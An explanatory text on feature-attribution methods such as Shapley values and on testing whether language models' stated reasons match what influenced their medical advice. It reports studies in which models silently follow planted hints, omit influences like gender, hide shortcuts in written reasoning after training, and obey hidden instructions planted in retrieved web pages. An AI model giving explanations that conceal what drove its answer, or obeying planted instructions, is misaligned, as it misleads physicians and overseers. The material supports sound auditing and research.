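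The program can fill in missing inputs from what is known, by taking their values from past patients who match this one on the inputs already added. It can also fill them in independently, by taking the values from past patients chosen at random. Researchers call the results conditional (or observational) and marginal (or interventional) Shapley values. For the example patient, in percentage points, they are:

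| Input | Filled in from what is known | Filled in independently |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom | +26.9 | +22.0 |
| First test | +19.6 | +34.1 |
| Second test | +19.6 | 0 |
| Young age | −18.9 | −8.9 |

Under the first rule, once the second test is set to positive, every matching patient also has a positive first test. The model's average output therefore rises from 10% to 50%, and this increase is attributed to the second test. Under the second rule, the first test's value comes from a random patient regardless of the second test's result, so the second test has no effect.

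The other figures also change. If the program knows only that the first test is positive, filling in the symptom and age independently gives 32.7% instead of 50%. This method draws both values from the clinic's patients in general, even though people who test positive are more likely to have the symptom and to be older.

*The case for filling in independently.* If a physician corrects a mistyped second test result, the model's output stays at 57.1%, so a ranking that gave the result 19.6 points misleads the physician about the program. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) works through a similar model with two inputs and calls the conditional values misleading for this reason. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing and colleagues recommend independent filling for almost all purposes, because conditional filling treats an association between inputs as an effect on the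 output.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, tested both rules on a logistic regression that predicted whether borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's inputs and replaced the top ones with their average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the independent ranking. This was almost certain in advance, because in a logistic regression an input's independent Shapley value in log-odds is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the log-odds change when the average replaces it. The experiment does show how much less an applicant could reduce the predicted risk by following the other ranking.

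The case for filling in inputs from what is known is that independent filling creates patients who could not exist. If a model used both tests, the program would run it on patients with one positive and one negative result. The training data contained no such patients, so the model's output for them is arbitrary, and the ranking would depend on that output. Two models could agree on every real patient and still get different rankings. Aas and colleagues raised this objection for models used in risk management.

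Filling in missing inputs from the known ones can also reveal indirect influence. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Conditional Shapley values also credited body mass index, which the model did not use but is correlated with waist size. A lender that has removed a sensitive characteristic from its model might want this warning that other inputs are standing in for it, although simply checking correlations could also reveal this. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a disagreement among researchers over whether crediting unused inputs is a strength or a paradox.

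The rule also suits people who are more interested in the world than in the model. In another experiment, Chen, Janizek and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Their model tended to use only one gene from each group of similar genes. Ranking by conditional values found more of the 40 true genes because it spread credit across each group. The researchers could also spread the credit by training a different kind of model and keeping independent filling.

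Independent filling is also easier in practice, because it needs only a sample of past cases. Filling in from what is known requires past patients who match on the known inputs, and few match on several inputs or even on one exact height. Developers therefore usually have to train another model to estimate the missing values, and they have little means of checking it. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by filling in from what is known, then suggested assuming that inputs are independent to make the calculation practical. TreeSHAP has a version for each method, so developers have to check which one their software uses.

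Independent filling is the better default for an explanation facility that tells users why a program gave its advice, with nearly duplicate inputs grouped together. Grouping keeps the program from dividing a repeated test's influence among several inputs, and it removes the most unrealistic combinations of patient data. An auditor looking for hidden reliance on a sensitive characteristic should also run the other rule.

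The baseline depends on which past cases are chosen. A 70-year-old's age may dominate a prediction of death when compared with all adults, but it contributes nothing when compared with other 70-year-olds. A fixed baseline of zeros is even riskier, because the result can depend on how the data are coded. In an example from the 2022 survey by Chen and colleagues, a model's prediction is lower for men. For the same man and the same model, being male has no influence on the prediction if men are coded as 0, and an influence of −10 if they are coded as 1.

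### Prescience

Lundberg and colleagues built Prescience from the records of 53,126 operations at two hospitals. It predicts hypoxemia, which they defined as a blood oxygen saturation of 92% or lower. Monitors already sound an alarm when oxygen falls, but by then the anesthesiologist can only react.

The display shows the odds of hypoxemia relative to normal and the factors that multiply them. In one example, a normal pulse multiplies the odds by 0.75, a low volume of air per breath by 1.4, a high body mass index by 1.9 and all other factors together by 1.2, which makes the odds 2.4 times normal. The anesthesiologist can change the volume of air per breath but not the body mass index.

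These factors are Shapley values calculated in log-odds and converted to multipliers for display. The program treats related inputs as one, such as three running averages of the oxygen reading over different lengths of time and a measure of how much the reading varies. It fills in missing inputs independently, using 20 typical cases that summarize the whole dataset. With these shortcuts, an explanation took less than five seconds.

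The developers also learned from the rankings that, before an operation began, the patient's hospital was one of the strongest influences on the predicted risk. One of the two hospitals in the data was a major trauma center with sicker patients. A model that relies on this difference may fail at a third hospital.

Five anesthesiologists then judged the risk in replayed cases, some with Prescience's help and some without. The researchers measured how often a case that led to hypoxemia received a higher risk estimate than one that did not. Guessing would score 50%. For predictions during surgery, the doctors scored 66% alone and 78% with Prescience. For predictions before surgery, they scored 60% alone and 76% with Prescience.

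The doctors who had Prescience's help saw the predicted risk and its explanation together, so the gain may have come entirely from the prediction. Prescience alone scored 81% and 83%, better than the doctors who used it. When those doctors departed from its estimate, they were wrong more often than right, so there is no sign that the explanations helped them catch its errors. The researchers estimated that Prescience could raise the share of events doctors anticipate from 15% to 30%, but they had assumed the 15%. They called for trials during live operations.

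The University of Washington's *Prescience interpretable machine learning system for predicting complications during surgery* (2018) reported that the team still planned to refine the system before hospitals used it. Two later studies by other groups used past records to predict low oxygen in children under anesthesia. *Machine learning-based prediction of intraoperative hypoxemia for pediatric patients* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used readings taken every two seconds to predict it one minute ahead. *Hypoxemia prediction in pediatric patients under general anesthesia using machine learning* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2026) added external validation, a test on data from outside the set used to build the model. Wang and colleagues reviewed anesthesia research up to March 2026 and found no prospective trial that compared AI with explanations against the same AI without them.

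### What clinical systems use now

Wang and colleagues report that SHAP is now the most common explanation method in published prediction models for anesthesia. Researchers use it to explain predictions of low blood pressure, complications after surgery, sedation and nausea. Grad-CAM is the usual choice for images, and LIME is less common, perhaps because it is unstable. For brain-wave recordings and other measurements taken over time, some researchers report attention weights, which are numbers in certain neural networks that set how much each moment counts in a later calculation. Wang and colleagues caution against treating these weights as measures of influence, because very different weights can produce the same prediction.

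*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) covers systems from across medicine that researchers have tried out with clinicians. These systems include SHAP rankings for deaths in children's intensive care and for sepsis treatment, and LIME rankings for diagnosing sepsis. The survey also covers systems that don't need a method like SHAP or LIME, including Kyrimi and colleagues' belief network for blood clotting.

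Published research is a poor guide to what hospitals have installed. The Hypotension Prediction Index, a commercial device that warns of low blood pressure, has clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration and is in daily use at many centers. Its algorithm is secret, and clinicians cannot see which inputs caused an alert. A Korean model for kidney injury, built on data from 239,267 operations, has a ranking of its inputs overall but not for individual patients. Most models for delirium after surgery come with no explanation.

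One of the more developed examples is a model that predicts lung complications in patients aged 65 and over, with a 20-input version available as a web tool. SHAP ranked three measures of how hard the ventilator was working against the lungs as the leading factors under the anesthesiologist's control. This ranking shows which inputs influenced the model's predictions, but it would take a trial to establish whether changing the ventilator settings would prevent complications.

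Some developers may not need any of these methods. Wang and colleagues cite several recent anesthesia studies in which logistic regression matched or nearly matched the accuracy of complex models. The regression's weights can be listed directly on a balance sheet, with no sampling and no second model to check.

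## Tracing what influenced a language model's advice

Suppose a physician types the example patient's record into a language model and asks whether to treat. The reply will usually contain a recommendation and some reasons for it, such as the positive test and the symptom. No fixed form divides the case into inputs, and the model has no list of weights for them to print. For most users, the reasons the model gives are the closest thing available to a ranking of the inputs.

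A fact in the record influenced the recommendation if changing that fact would have changed the recommendation. A model's explanation can cite facts that made no difference or omit some that did.

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of explanations that omit an influence. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, each with a couple of good qualities. Over 100 runs, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations mentioned traits or skills in 85% of the runs and age in 62%, but never gender. When the researchers swapped only the genders, the model chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time instead of 26%. The swap showed that gender influenced the model's choice, which the explanations alone could not have revealed.

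### Editing one fact at a time

The nurse experiment applies leave-one-out influence to text. A developer can do the same with any case:

1. Phrase the question so that the answer is one of a few options, such as "treat" or "do not treat", and run the model many times on the original case. Language models choose their words partly at random, so one answer is not enough.
2. List the facts in the case.
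3. Write a version of the case with one fact changed or removed and everything else the same.
4. Run the model on this version as many times as on the original, and compare how often it gives each answer.
5. Count how many of the explanations mention the fact, and put that count beside the measured effect.

The third step causes the most trouble. Changing a patient's sex in the first line achieves little if a later line mentions a pregnancy. Removing a fact also tests something different from changing it, since a missing test result is not the same as a negative one. Facts that repeat each other, like the example patient's two tests, have to be removed together.

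The fourth step needs many runs. When a model's answers are evenly split, chance alone typically produces a gap of about 10 percentage points between two sets of 50 runs, so a gap of less than 20 points is weak evidence of influence. A case with 12 facts has 13 versions, which makes 650 runs at 50 runs each. That is reasonable for testing a sample of cases before release, but less so when a physician is waiting for the answer.

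### Comparing measured effects with stated reasons

Matton and colleagues automated this procedure. A second language model, GPT-4o, listed the concepts in each question, wrote the edited versions, and read the explanations to judge which concepts they presented as influential. Each concept then has two numbers. The first is its effect on the answers, averaged over the edited versions:

effect = sum over the possible answers of: P(answer | edited case) × ln [ P(answer | edited case) / P(answer | original case) ]

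This is the cross-entropy measure that INSITE used, with the two sets of probabilities swapped. For gender in the nurse question, it equals 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74) = 0.42. The second number is the share of explanations, across the original and edited cases together, that give the concept as a reason, and it is zero for gender.

A model's faithfulness on a question is the correlation between the two numbers across all the question's concepts. It is 1 if mentions rise exactly in step with effects, 0 if the two are unrelated, and negative if the explanations tend to mention less influential concepts more often. Because 50 runs per version give noisy estimates, the researchers fitted one statistical model to all the questions in a dataset, assuming that similar concepts have effects of similar size.

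One test of the method used 30 patient cases from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing exam questions. It involved only removing facts, not altering them, because it is hard to say how a small change in a clinical measurement should affect the answer. Faithfulness averaged 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The margins of error are so wide (0.01 to 0.59 for Claude) that the order of the models means little. All three models are now old, but the method works on any model that will answer the same question repeatedly.

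In one of the cases, a 19-year-old woman collapses at cheerleading practice, insists that she is not underweight, and refuses fluids and meals. The question asks for the best long-term treatment. Claude's results for three of the facts were:

| Fact in the case | Measured effect | Explanations that give it as a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival ("alert and oriented") | 0.32 | 0% |
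| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

A physician reading these explanations would conclude that the vital signs and the refusal determined the advice, but the patient's mental status had a larger effect than either.

The overall score can hide an omission like this. In a separate test of social bias, the models read about a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and were asked which was incompetent. The men's wealth had an effect of 0.28 on GPT-3.5's answers, about three quarters of the effect of what they were doing (0.37). Nearly every explanation cited what they were doing, but only 2% cited their wealth. The model still scored 0.72 because the third concept, the event they had signed up for, had little effect and was rarely cited. A developer can catch such omissions by reading the list of concepts as well as the score.

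GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o nearly always answered that the bake-sale question was too ambiguous to decide. When the researchers removed the details about the men's wealth, the question was just as ambiguous, but both models often picked the man who had asked for help. Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which teaches models to avoid potentially harmful judgments. The models' caution was probably desirable, but their explanation did not give its cause.

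### Medical studies from 2026

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) used a simpler test on six language models and 150 MedQA questions. Each model answered a question and named up to five clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. Removing a cited concept changed the answer only 23.3% of the time.

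The other three quarters were not necessarily invented. Exam cases often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so removing one may change nothing, as with the example patient's repeated test. A clue may also move a model from a slight preference to near certainty without changing its answer.

Both effects should be strongest on easy questions, which may explain what Bolla and colleagues call the correctness paradox. On average, 21.2% of the cited concepts changed the answer when removed if the model had been right, compared with 39.8% if it had been wrong. The researchers suspect that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and rationalize them afterwards. But a correct answer is harder to change when the model gives it consistently, and a model whose answers vary between runs will sometimes change its answer even when nothing is removed. The score counts every such change as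 an effect of the removal. On the questions where one model, MedGemma, gave its most common answer in fewer than 70% of runs, 90% of removals changed the answer.

It is also unclear what the researchers removed in their worked example, which concerns a newborn with a heart defect. They count three concepts as having caused the answer, but two of these, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, are conclusions the model drew and do not appear in the printed description of the newborn.

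The comparison between models is more useful to a hospital that wants to check one model against another. Pairs of models chose the same answer 81% of the time, but only 8.8% of the concepts cited by either model were cited by both. Some of that gap may come from differences in wording. Even so, agreement on a diagnosis does not necessarily confirm either model's reasons.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. For each step of a model's written reasoning, they replaced the matching part of the question with "REDACTED" and asked again. The answer changed for about 10% of the steps. For ChatGPT-5, redaction corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right answers wrong, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. However, the correction rate is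 based on only the eight questions ChatGPT-5 had originally answered wrong, and its accuracy across all the redacted versions fell by about two percentage points.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can test for an influence despite redundant clues if they add that influence themselves. Afolabi and colleagues asked each question unchanged, then again with a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" at the end. They recorded whether the model chose the hinted option and whether its explanation mentioned the hint.

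When the hint was wrong, Gemini chose the hinted option 85% of the time, Claude 80% and ChatGPT 74%. Without hints, the models answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly, so the hint must have caused most of these errors. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it in 51% of the cases with a wrong hint, but that figure includes cases in which it rejected the hint, so it doesn't measure how often Claude disclosed a hint it had followed.

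Physicians may give a model hints without meaning to, as in "I think this is pneumonia, do you agree?" A model that agrees may list clinical reasons without mentioning the physician's opinion. These percentages may not carry over to real consultations, because a bare statement of the correct answer influences a model more than a colleague's hunch does. A physician who wants an independent opinion can ask again in a new conversation and leave the hunch out.

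Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, a 2025 paper, found that their reasoning was more faithful than that of other models, but not entirely faithful. It looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. One sign of it is a model that gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports each answer with different arguments. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier approach in which researchers cut the written reasoning short, reworded it or inserted a mistake. If the answer stays the same after the mistake, the model probably did not depend on that step.

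Training can make a model's written reasoning less revealing. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), Google reported in October 2026 on a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. In that run, the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Some researchers try to read the model's internal activity directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe the activity in words and another to reconstruct it from the description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that tools for inspecting internal activity have become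 more urgent because more capable models may do more of their thinking without writing it down (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

### Removing passages from the supplied text

Many systems give the language model documents to work from, such as a treatment guideline or a patient's notes. Editing every fact in a long guideline would take far too many runs. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove many sentences at once instead:

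1. The program splits the supplied text into sentences, and the user selects a statement in the model's response.
2. The program makes a number of copies of the text, each with a random selection of about half the sentences missing.
3. For each copy, it calculates how probable it is that the model would write the same statement. It does not need a new response, because the model assigns a probability to each successive word of the old one, and the program multiplies these together.
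4. It converts the probabilities to log-odds and fits a linear equation with one coefficient per sentence, using a technique called LASSO that sets most coefficients to zero.
5. It ranks the sentences by their coefficients.

With natural logarithms, a coefficient of 2.2 means that including the sentence multiplies the odds of the statement by about nine. The positive test multiplies the example patient's odds of disease by the same amount.

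In one case, 32 copies were enough for a text of 98 sentences, although ordinary regression cannot determine 98 coefficients from 32 results. The method works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, so most coefficients are close to zero. Random removal also detects repeated facts, because two sentences that state the same fact are both missing from about a quarter of the copies.

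Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with two small language models on up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections. They removed the top-ranked sentences and measured how far the probability of the statement fell. ContextCite matched or beat every alternative, including rankings by attention weights and by similarity of meaning. Attention weights performed nearly as well with one model but badly with the other, which is another reason not to rely on them as a measure of influence.

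ContextCite can also expose tampering. A retrieved web page might contain a hidden instruction to recommend a particular drug. When the researchers planted instructions that changed the model's response, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

Developers need the model's word probabilities to use this method, and some commercial services do not provide them. The method can also underestimate the guideline's influence on long responses, because the program leaves the earlier part of the response in place when it scores a statement. If the first sentence names a drug and the third repeats the name, the model can copy it from the first sentence no matter what the program removes from the guideline. The method then attributes little of the third sentence to the guideline, although the guideline may have been the original source.

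### Checking a citation

A language model can also cite its sources, and a citation looks like a statement of influence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sources that support a statement from sources that caused the model to write it. Developers usually get citations by training or prompting the model to produce them, and researchers then judge them by whether they support the text. A full check covers both:

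1. Take one statement and find the passage it cites, to confirm that the passage exists.
2. Read whether the passage supports the statement for this patient. A guideline's adult dose, for example, does not support the same dose for a child.
3. Remove the passage, together with any others that contain the same information, and measure how much less likely the statement becomes.

| | Removal makes the statement much less likely | Removal makes little difference |
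|---|---|---|
| **The passage supports the statement** | The model used the source, and the source backs it up | The statement may be right, but the model would have made it anyway, perhaps from its training |
| **The passage does not support it** | The model probably misread the source | The citation is decoration |

A physician deciding about one patient can often stop after the second step, because a good source supports the advice whether or not the model used it. The third step is more important for whoever maintains the system, because if a model recommends a drug based on its training and cites the hospital's guideline without using it, the recommendation may stay the same after the hospital revises the guideline.

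Identifying influential passages can also help catch errors. Cohen-Wang and colleagues asked the model Llama-3-8B to judge whether its own answers were correct, using 1,000 questions from each of two collections. It did substantially better when given only the sentences ContextCite ranked highest than when given the whole text, presumably because a misread sentence is easier to spot without dozens of irrelevant ones around it.

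### What an unfaithful explanation is good for

A physician can judge a model's explanation on medical grounds, as they would a colleague's suggestion, without knowing whether the stated reasoning produced the advice. If the explanation for advising against a drug is that it is dangerous in kidney failure, the physician can look up whether that is true. The explanation may also reveal that the model has misread the record, for instance by describing a pregnant patient as not pregnant, or it may mention a diagnosis that nobody had considered.

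*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' explanations of their own answers help people predict the models' behavior. This is compatible with the omissions in the nurse and cheerleader cases, because an explanation can leave out one influence and still be informative about others.

Bolla and colleagues recommend that developers treat explanations as hypotheses about the model's reasoning and test them by editing the case. But developers who edit only the facts cited in an explanation will miss any influences it omits. They should also edit facts that ought not to matter, such as the patient's insurance, and any opinion the physician has expressed. To check whether a model treats men and women differently, an auditor should set aside records where sex is medically relevant, change the sex in a sample of the rest, and compare the advice, even if no explanation has mentioned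 sex.

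## Checking that a ranking is true to the system

A ranking calculated by software needs checking against the model's behavior, just as a language model's stated reasons do. The program may sample too few combinations of inputs, use a different baseline from the one it reports, or contain a bug. Medical plausibility is a poor check, because a plausible ranking may list the inputs a physician would have relied on instead of those the model relied on.

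An auditor can run five tests on a sample of cases, including some that the system got wrong. Each test can fail a good ranking or pass a bad one, so no single result is conclusive. Before starting, the auditor should write down what the ranking is supposed to measure: the output and its scale, the baseline, the rule for missing inputs, and which inputs are grouped. Sarpong and Commey argue that influence scores are meaningful only relative to choices like these, and that studies should report them.

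### Remove the top-ranked inputs

If the inputs at the top of a ranking influenced the conclusion most, removing them should change the conclusion a lot. The auditor removes the highest-ranked input, then the top two, then the top three, and compares each result with the result of removing the same number of inputs at random. The ranking fails the test if removing its top inputs changes the conclusion no more than removing random ones.

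The example patient, whose two tests always agree, shows how this can go wrong. Both rankings below use Shapley values in percentage points. Scoring the tests separately puts the symptom first, while scoring them as a group puts the tests first.

| Findings removed | Tests scored separately | Tests scored as a group | Random choice (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| One | 25% | 57.1% | 54.8% |
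| Two | 25% | 12.9% | 45.5% |
| Three | 3.6% | 3.6% | 33.6% |

The grouped ranking looks worse than chance after one removal, because the remaining test still gives the same information, but it is well ahead after two. Neither ranking is wrong, but a single cut-off can favor either one, so the auditor should remove known duplicates together and report the results after each removal.

With a learned model, the auditor also has to choose what replaces a removed input. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) describes how influence scores in flood detection from satellite radar images shift when researchers change how they cover up parts of an image. A removal test involves the same choice, so it is worth running with at least two kinds of replacement. The test also tends to favor rankings that used the same replacement values, as in the loan-default experiment by Chen, Janizek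 and colleagues, where it was almost certain in advance which ranking would score best.

Replacing inputs can also create patient records unlike any in the training data. *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI* (Främling, 2023) suggests treating an output outside its permitted range, such as a probability above 100%, as one warning sign. Some researchers avoid such records by retraining the model without the removed inputs. But the retrained model may rely on inputs that the original ignored, so the result no longer describes the system under audit.

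### Test on a model whose workings are known

Nobody has the correct ranking for a complex model, but the auditor can run the same explanation software on a model simple enough to check by hand.

The example clinic's logistic regression will do. It has one test, and its coefficients in decibans are +19.1 for a positive test, +12.0 for the symptom and −7.8 for young age. If the software fills in missing inputs independently and works in log-odds, each Shapley value should equal the coefficient times the patient's distance from the average. Among all the clinic's patients, 18% test positive, 26% have the symptom and 56% are young. The values for the example patient should therefore be:

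- test: 19.1 × (1 − 0.18) = +15.7
- symptom: 12.0 × (1 − 0.26) = +8.9
- young age: −7.8 × (1 − 0.56) = −3.4

If the software returns something else, it has a bug, uses too few samples, or uses a different baseline or rule from the one documented.

Another approach is to add an input that should not matter and check that it gets a low score. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) tests FeatureSHAP, a program that scores the parts of a request to a code-writing model, by inserting either random noise or realistic-looking material that is irrelevant to the task. Realistic material is the harder test, because a method might give gibberish a low score but still give a high score to anything that looks like a normal part of a request.

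For image models, researchers can design a task so that they know which part of the picture the model needs. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one model to name the digit and another to name the shape. A correct heat map highlights the digit for the first model and the shape for the second.

A method fails the test if it gives a high score to an input the auditor considers irrelevant or misses the deciding input. But the auditor may be wrong about which inputs affect the system. A language model may be distracted by irrelevant text, in which case a high score for that text is correct. Removing the text and running the model again will often show whether it had an effect. Passing the test on a simple model is also limited evidence that the method works on a complicated one, where inputs interact.

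### A deciding input that scores zero

Even when the workings are completely known, people can disagree about the right ranking. Take a system with two inputs, A and B, whose four combinations are equally likely. Its outputs are:

| | B = 0 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **A = 0** | 4 | 0 |
| **A = 1** | 1 | 1 |

When both inputs are 1, A alone determines the output, since B makes no difference once A is 1. Yet the Shapley values are 0 for A and −0.5 for B.

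The average output is 1.5 when no inputs are known. Adding A first lowers it to 1 (−0.5), and adding A after B raises it from 0.5 to 1 (+0.5), so A's effects average 0. Adding B first lowers the output from 1.5 to 0.5 (−1), and adding B after A changes nothing, so B's effects average −0.5. Because the inputs are independent, both rules for missing inputs give the same values, and more sampling would not help.

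Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva use cases like this to criticize Shapley values in general. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) looks for minimal sets of inputs that guarantee the output whatever values the other inputs take. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set. Here A alone guarantees the output, so A is relevant and B is not. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that an irrelevant input can outrank a relevant one, and that a relevant input can score zero while an irrelevant one does not. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a three-input example in which the only relevant input scores 0 and the other two score +0.08 and −0.5.

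The reply is that Shapley values measure something different, namely how much each input contributes to the output's departure from the average, which here is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The average is as high as 1.5 only because one combination produces a 4. Learning that B is 1 rules out the 4, which lowers the expected output. Learning that A is 1 rules out both the 4 and the 0, and ruling out the 0 raises the expected output. The values are therefore correct as an explanation of why the output is below average.

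This justifies the arithmetic better than it justifies showing users a "0" beside A. Most users would take the 0 to mean that A made no difference, although changing A would turn the output from 1 to 0 and changing B would do nothing. A scores exactly 0 only if the output for A = 0 and B = 0 is 4, but B misleadingly outranks A whenever that output is greater than 2.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) anticipates two objections. The first is that other versions of Shapley values exist, including some with a chosen baseline. The choice of baseline changes the ranking here. Compared with the single case A = 0, B = 1, A scores +1 and B scores 0, as most people would expect. Compared with A = 0, B = 0, however, A scores −1 and B scores −2, so B again ranks above A. The second objection is that the examples are small and artificial. Huang and Marques-Silva answer that they have found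 a vast number of them, and later work extends the problem to regression models with smooth outputs. These findings show that the problem is not limited to one tiny system, but they do not show how often it affects the models that hospitals and lenders use.

The critics now propose to repair the scores. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) keep Shapley's averaging but change the quantity being divided. Marques-Silva (2026) was still arguing for a replacement in July 2026, in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. Létoffé and colleagues base the new quantity on whether a set of inputs guarantees the output. If a set counts as 1 when it guarantees the output and 0 when it does not, A scores 1 and B scores 0.

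That version no longer shows whether an input raised or lowered the output. Checking every possible combination is also slow for large models, and if the output is a number, the developer must decide how big a change counts as a different answer. Relevance can also be too broad, because an input counts as relevant even if it matters only in a combination that will never occur in practice.

Främling separates influence from importance, meaning how far the output *could* move if the input changed. In a student's average grade, a course's importance is its number of credits. Whether the course pulled the average up or down has an answer only against a baseline, such as other students' grades. The two-input case gives a different answer for each question:

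| Question about the case A = 1, B = 1 | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| What is its share of the departure from the average? | 0 | −0.5 |
| How much does it change the expected output if added last? | +0.5 | 0 |
| Does it guarantee the output by itself? | Yes | No |
| How much of the output's full range can changing it cover? | 25% | 0% |

A developer who displays Shapley values can make misreading less likely by also recording each input's lowest and highest effect across the orders. For A, these are −0.5 and +0.5, so a label such as "mixed" would be better than a zero.

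### Scramble the model

A ranking should depend on what the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tests this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, all at once or one layer at a time, and comparing the heat maps before and after. If the map hardly changes, the method fails the test, because it produces much the same map for a model that has learned nothing.

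Some popular methods failed. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, two gradient-based methods, did not depend on the model's weights or training data. Such a map can still look convincing if it outlines the main object in the picture.

Another version of the test trains a new model on the same cases with their correct answers shuffled. At the example clinic, a simple model trained on shuffled diagnoses would give every patient a probability of about 10%, so every finding's influence should shrink almost to zero. The auditor has to compare the sizes of the influences before any rescaling, as well as their order, because software that rescales them to add up to 100% would still display a clear ranking when all of them are close to zero.

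The test result can depend on the pictures. If a picture contains only one object, maps for a trained and a scrambled model may look alike because there is little else to highlight. In the two-object tasks of *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, both guided backpropagation and the ordinary gradient passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the result also depends on how the auditor scrambles the model. A pass shows only that the explanation depends on the model, so a program that turned the weights into meaningless numbers would pass easily.

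### Repeat on near-identical cases

The auditor first runs the explanation software several times on the same case. Främling ran each method 50 times to see how much the scores varied. Any change in the ranking comes from the software, usually from random sampling, and more samples should reduce it.

Next, the auditor changes an input by an amount that should not matter, such as a tenth of a degree in the patient's temperature. If the output stays the same but the ranking changes substantially, that is a bad sign. A swap between two inputs with almost equal scores may not mean much, so the auditor should look at the scores as well as the order.

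An exact calculation can fail this test, as it does for the two-input system. If B changes from 1 to 0 while A stays at 1, the output is still 1. But A's Shapley value changes from 0 to −1 and B's from −0.5 to +0.5, which moves A from last place to first. The values change because setting A to 0 would give an output of 0 when B is 1, but 4 when B is 0.

Models can also have sharp thresholds. If a decision tree splits on whether a temperature is above 38 degrees, its output may change abruptly there, and a faithful ranking should change with it. Rewarding stability for its own sake would favor methods that blur such thresholds, and would give the highest score to a method that produced the same ranking for every patient.

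Developers can also build a system to produce misleading rankings, so an auditor should test the deployed system on cases its developers did not choose.

### Compare methods

Different methods often rank the same inputs differently. Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

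Disagreement between methods is a fault only if they are supposed to measure the same thing. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to how a method fills in missing inputs and how it treats effects that several inputs produce together. Methods can give different scores even to an input with a straight-line effect if it is correlated with other inputs. *GRANITE* looks for groups of cases within which the explanations agree, which could help a developer see where the choice of method matters least.

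The scale used for the output can also change the ranking. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) constructs a case in which two inputs tie when the program explains a model's underlying score but not when it explains the resulting probability. Likewise, for the example patient, each of the two tests has an effect equal in size to that of young age in decibans, but slightly larger in percentage points.

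An auditor who finds that two methods give different results can match their settings one at a time, starting with the baseline and the scale, then the rule for missing inputs and the grouping. If matching a setting removes the difference, that setting was the cause, and the developer should choose the value that fits the user's question. If two methods with the same definition still give different results after plenty of sampling, at least one has an error.

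If LIME and Kernel SHAP agree on a ranking, this is weaker evidence than it looks that the ranking is true to the system. Both methods run the model on artificial combinations of inputs, so the model's behavior on patients who could not exist can distort both rankings.

Checking a ranking against one from a simpler model that makes the same predictions can mislead, because models can agree on a prediction but rank the inputs differently. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared the top three inputs of pairs of models that had made the same prediction, across 20 datasets. At least one of the three inputs differed in 76.8% of the pairs, and all three differed in 8.0%. When one model used decision trees and the other was linear, at least one input differed in 87.6% of the pairs.

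In census data, for instance, sex sometimes ranked among a logistic regression's top three inputs but not among those of a tree-based model that had predicted the same outcome. A fairness auditor would find a concern in the first model but not in the second. Both rankings may be faithful, because two models can use different inputs to reach the same answer, so the auditor has to examine the model that makes the decisions.

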